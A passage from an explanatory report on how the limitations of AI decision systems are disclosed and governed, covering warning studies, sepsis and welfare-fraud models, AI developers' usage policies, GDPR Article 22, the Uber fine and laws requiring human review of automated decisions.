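Highlighting made people more sceptical of both good and bad advice, although the effect was not statistically significant for good advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice (p = 0.04). It had no such effect in a second task, in which people estimated the number of objects in a photo. The study tested three changes to the advice on two tasks, so one result at 0.04 could easily be due to chance. Each person answered only four questions, whereas a bank employee who sees the same disclaimer on every file will probably stop reading it.

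*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) calls this experiment the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That fits the overall results, since none of the warnings significantly improved people's final answers, but it seems to understate the effect of the disclaimer, which did change behaviour in one task.

More specific information about limitations has had small effects. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. One group had learned beforehand that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could change the result a lot. This group rated individual predictions differently from people who had seen no examples, but the two groups' trust in the system as a whole did not differ reliably. Participants' trust did not become more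 accurate over the 15 cases.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction. In their analysis, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust matched performance, and the introduction about 3%. But part of that 31% arises because the AI was right more often in some sets than in others, so the gap between trust and performance would differ between sets even if everyone gave the same trust ratings. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction 5.4%.

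### Whether people use confidence figures

A confidence figure is a warning about one case rather than the whole system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain, though only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which people's acceptance of an AI's answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on its stated confidence. In other work it reviews, hedged wording made people less likely to accept answers but no more accurate.

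Nizri and colleagues asked 175 people to act as loan officers, with a small bonus for good decisions. For each of 20 applications, participants gave a rating, saw a model's estimate of the chance of repayment, and could then change their rating. Calibrating the estimates made no clear difference to how closely people's decisions followed them or how much people trusted the model.

People followed the estimates more closely when the researchers exaggerated them. The exaggeration is based on prospect theory, from behavioural economics, which holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people react to a stated 90% as though it were 80%, the system shows 90% when the true figure is 80%. A bank should not do this, because its staff would be reading a false number. The researchers showed only that people followed the model more closely, which is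 harmful whenever the model is wrong. With the loan model, exaggerated estimates could lead staff to refuse even more self-employed applicants.

These experiments are a weak guide to what trained staff would do. In about 45% of the studies that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise, and a third used a simulated AI. None of the experiments described here tested what a bank does when it learns that a model fails for a particular group. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) offers some indirect support for specific warnings, citing earlier work in which showing people where and why an AI might fail improved their decisions more than general explanations of its reasoning. Still, the bank would be unwise to rely on a warning if it can stop the software from refusing self-employed applicants.

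### Arguments for keeping limitations private

Companies often cite trade secrecy as a reason for disclosing little. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* tested a questionnaire on three medical AI tools and found that business constraints were one of the main obstacles to answering it. Secrecy is a reasonable ground for withholding a formula or the name of a data supplier, but not error rates, because a competitor can't rebuild a loan model from the fact that it refuses 25% of creditworthy self-employed people. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can publish a great deal and stay in business. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were more open than others, perhaps because those customers ask for the information.

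Disclosing some limitations would help people cheat. If the model can't recognise forged payslips, the provider should tell the bank but not every applicant. Group error rates don't carry this risk, since nobody can use them to get a loan they shouldn't have. Providers can also game the disclosure by testing on easy cases or filling every field with vague text. Vague text would score well in an audit that counts completed fields.

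Liability is harder to deal with. A published figure of 25% gives refused applicants evidence for a complaint, so a cautious lawyer may well prefer "results may vary". A provider could also protect itself by listing every possible weakness, which would leave the bank to take the blame without knowing which weaknesses matter. But once Article 13 applies, saying nothing is legally risky too, because a bank that wrongly refused people could point out that the provider knew about the fault and didn't mention it.

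Providers can also lose sales by disclosing a system's limitations. A bank comparing two products may choose the one with no reported problems, even if its provider never looked for any. Buyers can make this less likely by asking every provider for the same table of error rates and treating an empty cell as a bad sign. A regulator could go further and require every provider to run the same test, so that none would benefit from not looking for problems.

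## How appropriate uses are defined and enforced

A table of error rates describes only the loans in the test. The software company's loan model is right for 94% of salaried people and 74% of the self-employed. A tenth of the borrowers in the company's test were self-employed, so the model was right in 92% of cases. At a bank where half of the applicants are self-employed, it would be right in only 84%.

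Whether a use is appropriate also depends on the task, the setting and the period. A good record at predicting who repays a loan is no evidence that the model can pick reliable tenants. If branch staff enter income before tax and the company fitted the weights to income after tax, the model's estimates of repayment will be too high. A test on loans from 2022 can't show how the model performs in a recession.

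### Writing down the intended purpose

A provider can fix these conditions in its statement of the intended purpose. For the loan model, it could write:

> Version 2.1 estimates how likely a salaried adult, applying alone, is to repay a personal loan of up to 30,000 euros. Lenders may use it to decide on new applications. It needs monthly income after tax from a payslip, debts and missed payments from a credit report less than 30 days old, and years at the current address. Loan officers who have taken our training course must be available to review refusals. Lenders must not use it for self-employed or joint applicants, for changing existing credit limits, or for choosing tenants or employees.

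Some of these exclusions reflect known faults, and others cover uses that the company has never tested.

Under the AI Act, the intended purpose also includes what the provider writes in its sales materials (European Commission, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). If the company's brochure shows a landlord using the score to check tenants, the sentence about tenants in the statement above may not protect the company.

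### A sepsis model in other hospitals

The best-documented failure outside a developer's own tests is a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a US supplier of hospital record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, meaning that a random patient with sepsis would get a higher score than a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

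Epic had reported much better results, partly because it defined the onset of sepsis differently. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used billing codes to define onset, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hospitals want a warning before doctors notice the illness, and billing codes don't reliably show when doctors noticed it.

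Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
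| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases too early for a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, but a hospital still can't just copy another's settings. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The last row shows the effect of a limitation that Epic discloses, which is that the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients fell ill during that time. The study excluded them, so the AUC of 0.82 doesn't cover them.

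Some of the differences probably arise because the patients differed. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when people arrive with it than when they develop it in hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), a separate test in Massachusetts, is consistent with this explanation. It found an AUC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

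Despite the published criticism, Epic said in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the original model. Epic's other tools show a similar gap between the company's figures and outside tests, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

### A welfare model and its public record

Amsterdam had a similar problem with Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and had the city run tests on the real outcomes.

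The model was trained on past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff normally flagged only about 7% of people. A difference like this can make a model much less useful even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a model flags 60% of the applications that need investigating and 25% of those that don't. If 500 of 1,000 applications need investigating, it flags 300 correctly and 125 wrongly, so 71% of its flags are right. If only 70 of the 1,000 need investigating, it flags 42 correctly and about 233 wrongly, so only 15% of its flags are right.

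The first version also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city changed the weights of the training cases, and the gap nearly disappeared. It then used the model on all new applications for three months in 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations mostly increased and were hardly more likely to be justified than before. The city shelved the project that November.

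Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but found the reversed bias harder to explain. A fairness result is a performance claim, and this one did not hold for the next group of applicants.

Public registers are supposed to let residents follow such projects. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* (2025) is the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's online list of algorithms. It describes the model's purpose, data sources and the staff who check each flag, and it marks the model as out of use. But it contains no results from the pilot, and two years after the pilot ended it still stated that the model selected cases better than staff and treated almost all groups more equally. A resident who read only the entry would think that Amsterdam had given up a fairer and more accurate system.

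One entry can't show how common this is, and Amsterdam was unusually open in other ways. Some authorities would have had nothing to publish. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. The AI Act will bar public bodies from using high-risk systems that aren't listed in an EU database, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. Registers would be more useful if they also gave the date and results of each system's latest test and explained why any abandoned system was dropped.

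### Models without a single purpose

A bank could also paste the applicant's file into a general-purpose model and ask whether to lend. The model's developer has no error rate for this use. Developers of general-purpose models publish usage policies that set conditions for whole categories of use, rather than describing one intended purpose. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the tracking site ConductAtlas. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and much shorter.

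| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses covered | Recommendations in 11 areas, including credit, jobs and benefits | High-stakes actions in areas such as credit, jobs and essential government services | Automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in high-risk domains |
| Human role | A qualified person reviews the recommendation and can change it | Human review | Human supervision |
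| Telling the affected person about the AI | Required | No general duty | No general duty |
| Exceptions | Some wholly favourable decisions need no review | Case-by-case approval for specific partners | Possible where public benefits substantially outweigh harms |

If the bank used Claude, Anthropic's model, to assess the loan applicant, someone with relevant training or experience would have to review the recommendation, and the bank would have to tell the applicant that it used AI. Google's policy doesn't require the bank to tell her. It also doesn't define "supervision", so the word could mean that an employee watches the overall refusal rate and never opens her file.

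Anthropic exempts paying insurance claims and granting public benefits from review, but not approving loans. It also exempts internal summaries that are not the final recommendation, though these could affect the decision. If Claude summarised a loan applicant's file and left out her hospital stay, the loan officer might refuse her without knowing about it. Anthropic does not allow Claude to be used for criminal justice decisions, such as whom to arrest or release, even with a reviewer.

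The rules have become broader. In an earlier policy update, Anthropic applied its high-risk requirements only to output that reached consumers, so an employer that ranked candidates for its own recruiters could argue that the requirements didn't apply. The current policy explicitly covers ranking candidates. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* required human review for automated "decisions", while the new one also covers transactions and submissions, which AI agents increasingly carry out. OpenAI's ban on evaluating people on the basis of "personal traits" is less clear. Read literally, it could rule out many hiring tools that the review clause seems to allow.

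All three companies monitor use. Anthropic may warn customers, slow their access or end it. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, mentions restrictions for repeated violations. But a developer can't tell from a request to assess a loan file whether an officer will read the answer or the bank will forward it straight to the applicant. None of the policies requires customers to keep records of their reviews. OpenAI and Google offer appeals to customers who lose access, but not to people whom a bank has refused. These policies are therefore probably better at stopping uses that are visible in the request, such as predicting crimes, than at making sure someone reviews a refusal.

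A usage policy may not settle a product's legal status. Under the European Commission's draft, a system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) expects this to be a problem for the many providers that advertise their products for recruitment or public-sector decisions. Another law firm, Arthur Cox, explains that requiring human review doesn't change whether a system is high-risk under the draft. The draft isn't binding, and the CJEU makes the final decision.

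### When a deployer changes the purpose

If the bank buys an assistant meant for sorting customers' letters and starts using it to judge creditworthiness, the new purpose makes the system high-risk. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the bank then becomes the system's provider and takes on a provider's duties. The same happens to a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system. It also happens to a company that sells one under its own name, although a contract can then allocate the duties differently. These rules also apply from December 2027.

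The assistant's original provider is then no longer responsible for that system, but it must help the bank. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The bank would then have to document and test another company's system without that company's help, so it has good reason to read the exclusions before starting. However, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2026) warns that the original purpose of general-purpose systems and agents can be hard to discern.

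If the bank instead builds its own credit system on someone else's model, it is the provider from the start. Article 25 requires the bank and the model's supplier to specify in a written agreement the information and technical access the bank will need.

### Keeping use within its limits

Before launch, a deployer should test the system on its own cases. Dutta and colleagues did this with a silent run, in which Epic's model scored patients in nine hospitals for more than five months while clinicians saw none of the results. This avoided a problem in the four-system study, where doctors saw the alerts and may have ordered more of the tests that define sepsis, making the model look more accurate. The silent run's results also depended on how the task was defined, with an AUC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 under three official definitions of sepsis.

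The bank can run its model for a few weeks without using its decisions to check the data and the refusal rate, but it needs old loans, and enough of them in each group, to measure accuracy. If the model would have refused 25% of 200 borrowers under 25 who repaid, the true rate among all such borrowers could plausibly be from 19% to 31%.

After launch, software can check each file before the model scores it. Epic's advice to ignore early scores without a blood count is one such check. The bank's software could send a file to a loan officer if the address is missing, the applicant is self-employed or the loan is above 30,000 euros.

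Drift is a change over time in the people a system scores or in how their data relate to the outcome. Lenders often track the first kind with the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (share now − share in the test) × ln(share now / share in the test)

By convention, a population stability index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. Suppose a bank scores every applicant and the share who are self-employed doubles from 10% to 20%. The index is only 0.08, but if the repayment and error rates within each group stay the same, wrongful refusals rise from 443 to 616 per 10,000 applicants. So the bank should also set separate alarms for groups on which the model is known to perform badly.

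The second kind of drift shows up only in outcomes. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the AUC every week and found no decline. A hospital soon learns who had sepsis, but a bank may wait years to see who repays. The bank can watch for missed payments in the first six months, and it could lend to a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse.

The AI Act will require deployers to monitor high-risk systems and to suspend them if they have reason to think that normal use presents a risk. For banks, following the existing financial rules on internal governance counts as monitoring. Article 26 sets no error rate at which a deployer has to stop, so the bank should choose one before launch, when nobody has a failing system to defend:

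> We stop using the model if the provider changes it without giving us new test results, if more than 5% of a week's files fail the input check, or if repayments in any group of at least 300 recent loans are five percentage points below the model's estimates. The head of credit may stop it sooner for any reason. Loan officers then decide all applications until the model passes a new local test, and they recheck the refusals made since the previous test.

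The minimum of 300 loans prevents most false alarms. If about 90% of borrowers repay, chance alone will rarely produce a gap of more than 3.4 points in a group that size.

The rule also depends on the bank keeping enough loan officers to take over. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of the sepsis model silently, side by side, but the hospitals already relied on them for patient care and could not turn off the alerts.

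## When a human must make or review the decision

The law may require a bank to keep loan officers even if its lending model works. Some laws allow only a person to make certain decisions. Others require a person to check a system's output before it takes effect, or to review the case if the affected person objects. Article 22 of the GDPR bans some automated decisions and allows others only if the people affected can ask for a human to intervene.

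### What Article 22 covers

Article 22(1) gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. As Rijo explains, the rule applies only if there is a decision, no human was meaningfully involved in it, and its effects are serious. The refusal of the applicant's loan meets all three conditions. Article 22 would not have applied if a loan officer had made a real decision, even if the officer had refused her for the same reasons as the model.

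A decision doesn't have to be a formal yes or no. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) do not rule out that showing someone particular content through an online platform's recommender system could count as a decision, notably where the consequences for that person can be serious.

The Working Party read the rule as a prohibition that binds the bank whether or not the applicant objects, even though the word "right" suggests that she has to object first. This reading helps people who don't know that software decided their case, and the EU's Court of Justice confirmed it in the SCHUFA judgment.

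The prohibition has three exceptions. A solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A bank would probably rely on the contract exception, but whether automation is "necessary" is hard to judge, because bank staff used to make lending decisions without computers. The Working Party thought an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might need software to produce a shortlist. A bank that receives 20 loan applications a day would have a weaker case for automation.

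If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The bank can use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, in an automated decision only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. It therefore couldn't add hospital stays to its model without meeting one of these conditions, even to help people like her.

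Under the contract exception, an automated refusal takes effect immediately, and a human reviews it only if the applicant asks. The Consumer Credit Directive now gives borrowers a similar right to human intervention whenever automated processing was part of their credit assessment.

### When the score is already the decision

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to an applicant in Germany after receiving a poor score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA outlined how it calculated scores but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case reported that a low score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

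In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA had argued that only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The Court objected that the applicant then could not demand the logic of the score from SCHUFA, which would have decided nothing, or get it from the lender, which did not know it.

As a result, adding a clerk at the end of a process doesn't necessarily take it out of Article 22. Credit bureaus may also need a law that authorises their scoring, because they usually have no contract with the people they score and haven't asked for their consent.

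The Court gave no figure for "strongly". A lender that refuses 99% of applicants below a cut-off clearly meets the test, but one that refuses 60% of them might not. A lender's records would help to show whether it meets the test. If it refuses almost all applicants just below the cut-off and accepts almost all those just above it, the score determines the outcome in these cases, even if the lender's procedures assign the decision to staff.

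### Uber's deactivated drivers

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far is the fine of 824.99 million euros that the Dutch data protection authority, the AP, imposed on Uber on 17 August 2026 over automated deactivations. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The AP handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists two earlier fines from the same proceedings: 10 million euros in 2023 for not informing drivers properly and 290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

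The case covers incidents from 2018 to 2022. The AP and Uber disagree about part of what happened:

| Reason for blocking an account | The AP's finding | Uber's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspected fraud, such as needless detours or accepting trips without meaning to complete them | Software suspended drivers temporarily, with no human involved | Suspensions were usually brief, and a human reviewed any permanent deactivation |
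| Low customer ratings | Software suspended drivers temporarily and, if the ratings stayed low, deactivated them permanently | Uber never automated permanent deactivations |

The AP concluded that these were solely automated decisions with significant effects, because a driver with a blocked account can't earn money through Uber. "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income," the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The AP also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation.

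Uber called the fine disproportionate and pointed out that its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute a suspension. But a chance to dispute a decision afterwards doesn't mean a human was involved in making it. Under Article 22, that chance is one of the safeguards a company must provide when an exception already allows it to automate the decision. A better argument is that the suspensions were short, since how long an effect lasts helps determine whether it is significant. But a few days without fares can still matter a great deal to a driver who lives on them.

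Uber also said that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and the drivers whom the software suspended on suspicion of fraud. It is more relevant to the size of the fine than to whether Uber broke the rule. The AP calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, which explains how it could reach roughly 6.5 million euros for each of those 126 drivers.

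According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the violations. It has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The dispute about permanent deactivations is factual, and Uber's logs should help resolve it if they show who did what before each account closed. The drivers will get nothing from the fine. Six years after the complaint, PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

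### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the rule as part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The proposal would turn Article 22 into a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, and make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

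EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, and AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. But automated decisions would still have been lawful only under one of the same three exceptions. The change to the contract exception seems more important. A company would no longer have had to explain why its staff couldn't do the work, so the bank with 20 applications a day could have automated as freely as the employer with tens of thousands. In the Commission's favour, a strict reading of "necessary" would allow almost no automated decisions under this exception, because people can make nearly any decision if they have enough time.

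The change may not survive. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, appeared to remove it. The Council announced its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes the position on personal data, AI training and cookies, but mentions no change to Article 22. Negotiations can start once the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The AI part of the package became law in July 2026, but the data part, which includes Article 22, has moved much more slowly (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The existing rule will therefore apply well into 2027 at least.

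In November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decisions in hiring as the topic of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027. National authorities can choose to join. Those that do will look at software that screens candidates, the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and candidates' right of access to information.

*Automated Recruitment*, an article by the compliance company Privacy Track, points out that a hiring tool can determine outcomes just by hiding low-ranked candidates from the recruiter's default view. Many employers say their software only supports recruiters, but suppose 400 people apply and the recruiter sees the top 50. Even if she considers all 50 carefully, no human has considered the other 350. The authorities haven't published their questions yet, so it isn't clear whether they will ask employers how often anyone opens the hidden applications.

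### When other laws bring in a human

Laws outside the EU differ in what triggers the human's involvement and when it happens.

| Law | Applies from | Trigger | When a human gets involved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | February 2026 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | After the decision, if the person asks |
| South Korea's data protection law | Already in force | An automated decision that significantly affects someone's rights or obligations | When the person refuses the automated decision |
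| California's privacy rules | January 2027 | A business uses technology to replace human judgement in a significant decision | Before the decision if the person opts out, or on appeal |
| California's SB 947 | July 2027 | An employer relies primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss someone | Before the employer acts |
| California's SB 1120 | January 2025 | A health insurer denies, delays or changes care because of medical necessity | A clinician makes the decision |

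The British rule reverses the EU's default. In the EU, the bank needs an exception before it may automate a significant decision, whereas in the UK it may do so unless the decision uses sensitive data, which is still restricted. The UK bank must tell the applicant about the decision and let her give her views, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A refused borrower would notice little difference, since in both places software refuses her and she can then ask for a person. The difference would matter more to a platform that deactivates drivers, because in the UK it would not first have to show that automation was necessary. A dispute there would be more likely to concern whether drivers could reach a human afterwards.

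California's privacy agency lets people opt out of automated decisions in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. Most businesses will probably prefer the appeal, because only some people will use it, whereas an opt-out requires a second process for making decisions without the software from the start.

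California's SB 1120 is the strictest law in the table. Software may help an insurer process requests for treatment, but only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. The software must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. The law doesn't require a clinician to approve care, so patients with straightforward requests need not wait for one.

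### Checking a system against its own data

SB 947, which California's governor signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must first have a human corroborate its output. GovBuddy's legislation-tracking page *SB 947* (2026) lists managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work and interviews with witnesses as possible evidence. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee gets written notice with the decision and can ask for a description of their data that the system used.

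The law's weakness is that it lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner was idle for 90 minutes, but the scanner was broken. A reviewer who opens the scanner's log will find 90 idle minutes, and the law allows the reviewer to stop there. An earlier version of the bill would have required "an independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis. Interviews would still have been optional, but rereading the scanner's log would hardly have met that requirement.

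The example resembles a real dispute. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a critical essay on the law, cites a 2018 letter in which a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its system generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon replied that supervisors could override the system. Both statements can be true. If supervisors rarely used that power, it would have changed little for the workers.

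The law's scope is also narrow. It covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring, so it doesn't protect rejected job applicants. It applies to employees, and the earlier version's references to "deactivation" are mostly gone, so it may not help drivers for companies like Uber, whom California generally treats as contractors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which would come to $63,000 for 126 violations, though a court could order further relief. Workers can't sue under the law themselves, as the legal scholar Robin Feldman told the Guardian, and have to rely on the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor.

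In proceedings about the review duty, once someone has shown that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. Without this provision, a dismissed worker would have to show what happened inside a process she never saw.

Employers objected to the burden. In 2025 the governor vetoed a broader bill, complaining of "unfocused notification requirements" for even the most innocuous tools, and SB 947 dropped the duty to tell workers about such systems in advance. A worker therefore learns of the system only after it has contributed to her dismissal, which is late to start collecting evidence about a faulty scanner.

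### Facts that are missing from the file

Unusual cases such as the loan applicant's hospital stay, which people often cite to justify human review, are a stronger reason to contact the affected person than to recheck the file. A loan officer who checked every refusal before it went out would see the same four inputs as the model, none of which includes the hospital stay. The officer could find out about it only by asking the applicant.

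The right to be heard leads to the same conclusion. Review on request gives people influence over the outcome because they start the review and can add information missing from the file. They have no such influence when an official checks the decision without hearing from them, however carefully.

Its weakness is that many people, like some of the housing applicants in Boston, never ask. An organisation can reduce this problem by contacting people first. For example, if a bank would refuse an applicant solely because of one record, it could phone the applicant to ask about that record before deciding.

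### Harm that a later correction can't undo

The best reason to review a decision before it takes effect is that it could cause irreversible harm. A patient who goes without treatment may become too ill to benefit from it later, and a driver whom Uber wrongly suspends for a week loses a week's fares. If a bank refuses a loan applicant on Monday and a reviewer approves the loan on Friday, she loses only a few days. Severity alone is a weaker reason, because even a very serious decision can be reviewed after it takes effect, if the person asks, as long as the organisation can fully reverse it in time.

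Organisations can sometimes make the harm reversible instead. A platform could pay drivers for the time they lost to a mistaken suspension, which would also give it a financial reason to make fewer mistakes.

Waiting for a human can also do harm. If a driver is inflating fares, passengers keep overpaying while the case waits for review. The platform could withhold payment for the suspicious trips and let the driver keep working until someone has reviewed them. If it must act immediately, for instance because a passenger may be in danger, it can suspend the driver first and have a person review the suspension within hours. Favourable decisions seldom need to wait, so it makes sense to require a clinician's decision only for denials.

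The time spent on reviews depends on which cases staff review. Suppose the bank's next 10,000 applicants resemble the borrowers in the software company's test, and each review takes 30 minutes. The model would refuse 1,186 applicants, 443 of whom would have repaid.

| Refusals that staff review | Reviews | Hours | Wrongful refusals among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, before they take effect | 1,186 | 593 | 443 |
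| Only the self-employed, before they take effect | 340 | 170 | 200 |
| On request, if 15% of refused applicants ask | 178 | 89 | About 66 |

The last column is an upper limit, since reviewers won't recognise every mistake. The last row also assumes that people who would have repaid are no more likely to ask than others. Reviewing only the self-employed would reach 45% of the wrongful refusals with 29% of the work, because the company's test has shown where the model fails. If staff cost 40 euros an hour, reviewing every refusal would cost about 24,000 euros, or 2.40 euros per application. A bank might earn that back from a few good loans. The same cost per decision would be far too high for a platform that makes millions of small decisions a day, although few of those decisions would be consequential.

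### Judgements that someone has to answer for

Some decisions require a judgment about what is right as well as a prediction. A manager considering whether to dismiss a slow worker may have to weigh the firm's interests against the worker's illness, her 20 years of service and what the firm promised her. Past cases can show what other managers did, but not whether they were right. The need for this judgment is the strongest argument for reserving a decision for people, with software supplying information at most.

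It doesn't extend to every decision that involves values. The bank's threshold of 50% is also a value judgement, about how many defaults to accept in order to make more good loans. Managers made that judgement once, for everybody. If each loan officer made it again for each applicant, people with identical files would get different answers depending on who read them. Consistency is an even better reason for automation where a legal rule leaves no discretion, such as a fixed asset limit for public housing. A human can still check that the recorded assets are correct. But consistency has little value when the rule is bad. The loan model, for example, consistently underestimates the self-employed.

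Human bias is a more serious objection to reserving decisions for people. A reviewer who shares the prejudices found in hiring experiments could replace a fair model's decisions with biased ones. An organisation can limit this by letting reviewers change refusals into approvals but not the reverse. Reviewers could still be more generous to people like themselves, so the organisation should compare their overrides across groups.

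Supporters of human review also say that someone must be responsible, but researchers have described how adding a human can blur responsibility. SmarterArticles cites Ben Wagner's term "quasi-automation", for systems in which people rubber-stamp the output, and Madeleine Clare Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. In the warehouse example, the reviewer signed the dismissal but had no say in how the software measures idle time.

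A company can be held responsible for AI decisions without a human reviewing every case. The AP fined Uber rather than an employee, and Uber can change its software. A human decision-maker adds something when they have independent grounds for a decision, the power to refuse and duties of their own. SB 947 requires only "a human", whereas a physician who denies care under SB 1120 has examined a medical question and can face discipline from a licensing board.

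## How often human reviewers catch an AI system's errors

A law can require a loan officer to review a scoring model's decisions, but the review helps applicants only if the officer notices the model's errors and leaves its correct decisions alone. Many reviewers find both difficult, and even a conscientious reviewer can make a good system worse.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system errs in a share e of cases, and reviewers correct a share c of its errors but wrongly override a share f of its correct outputs. Compared with using the system alone, review changes accuracy by:

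e × c − (1 − e) × f

The loan model errs in 8% of cases, so 10,000 applications produce 800 errors and 9,200 correct decisions. If loan officers correct 30% of the errors, the result depends on how many correct decisions they spoil:

| | f = 2% | f = 3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors corrected | 240 | 240 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 184 | 276 |
| Net change in correct decisions | +56 | −36 |

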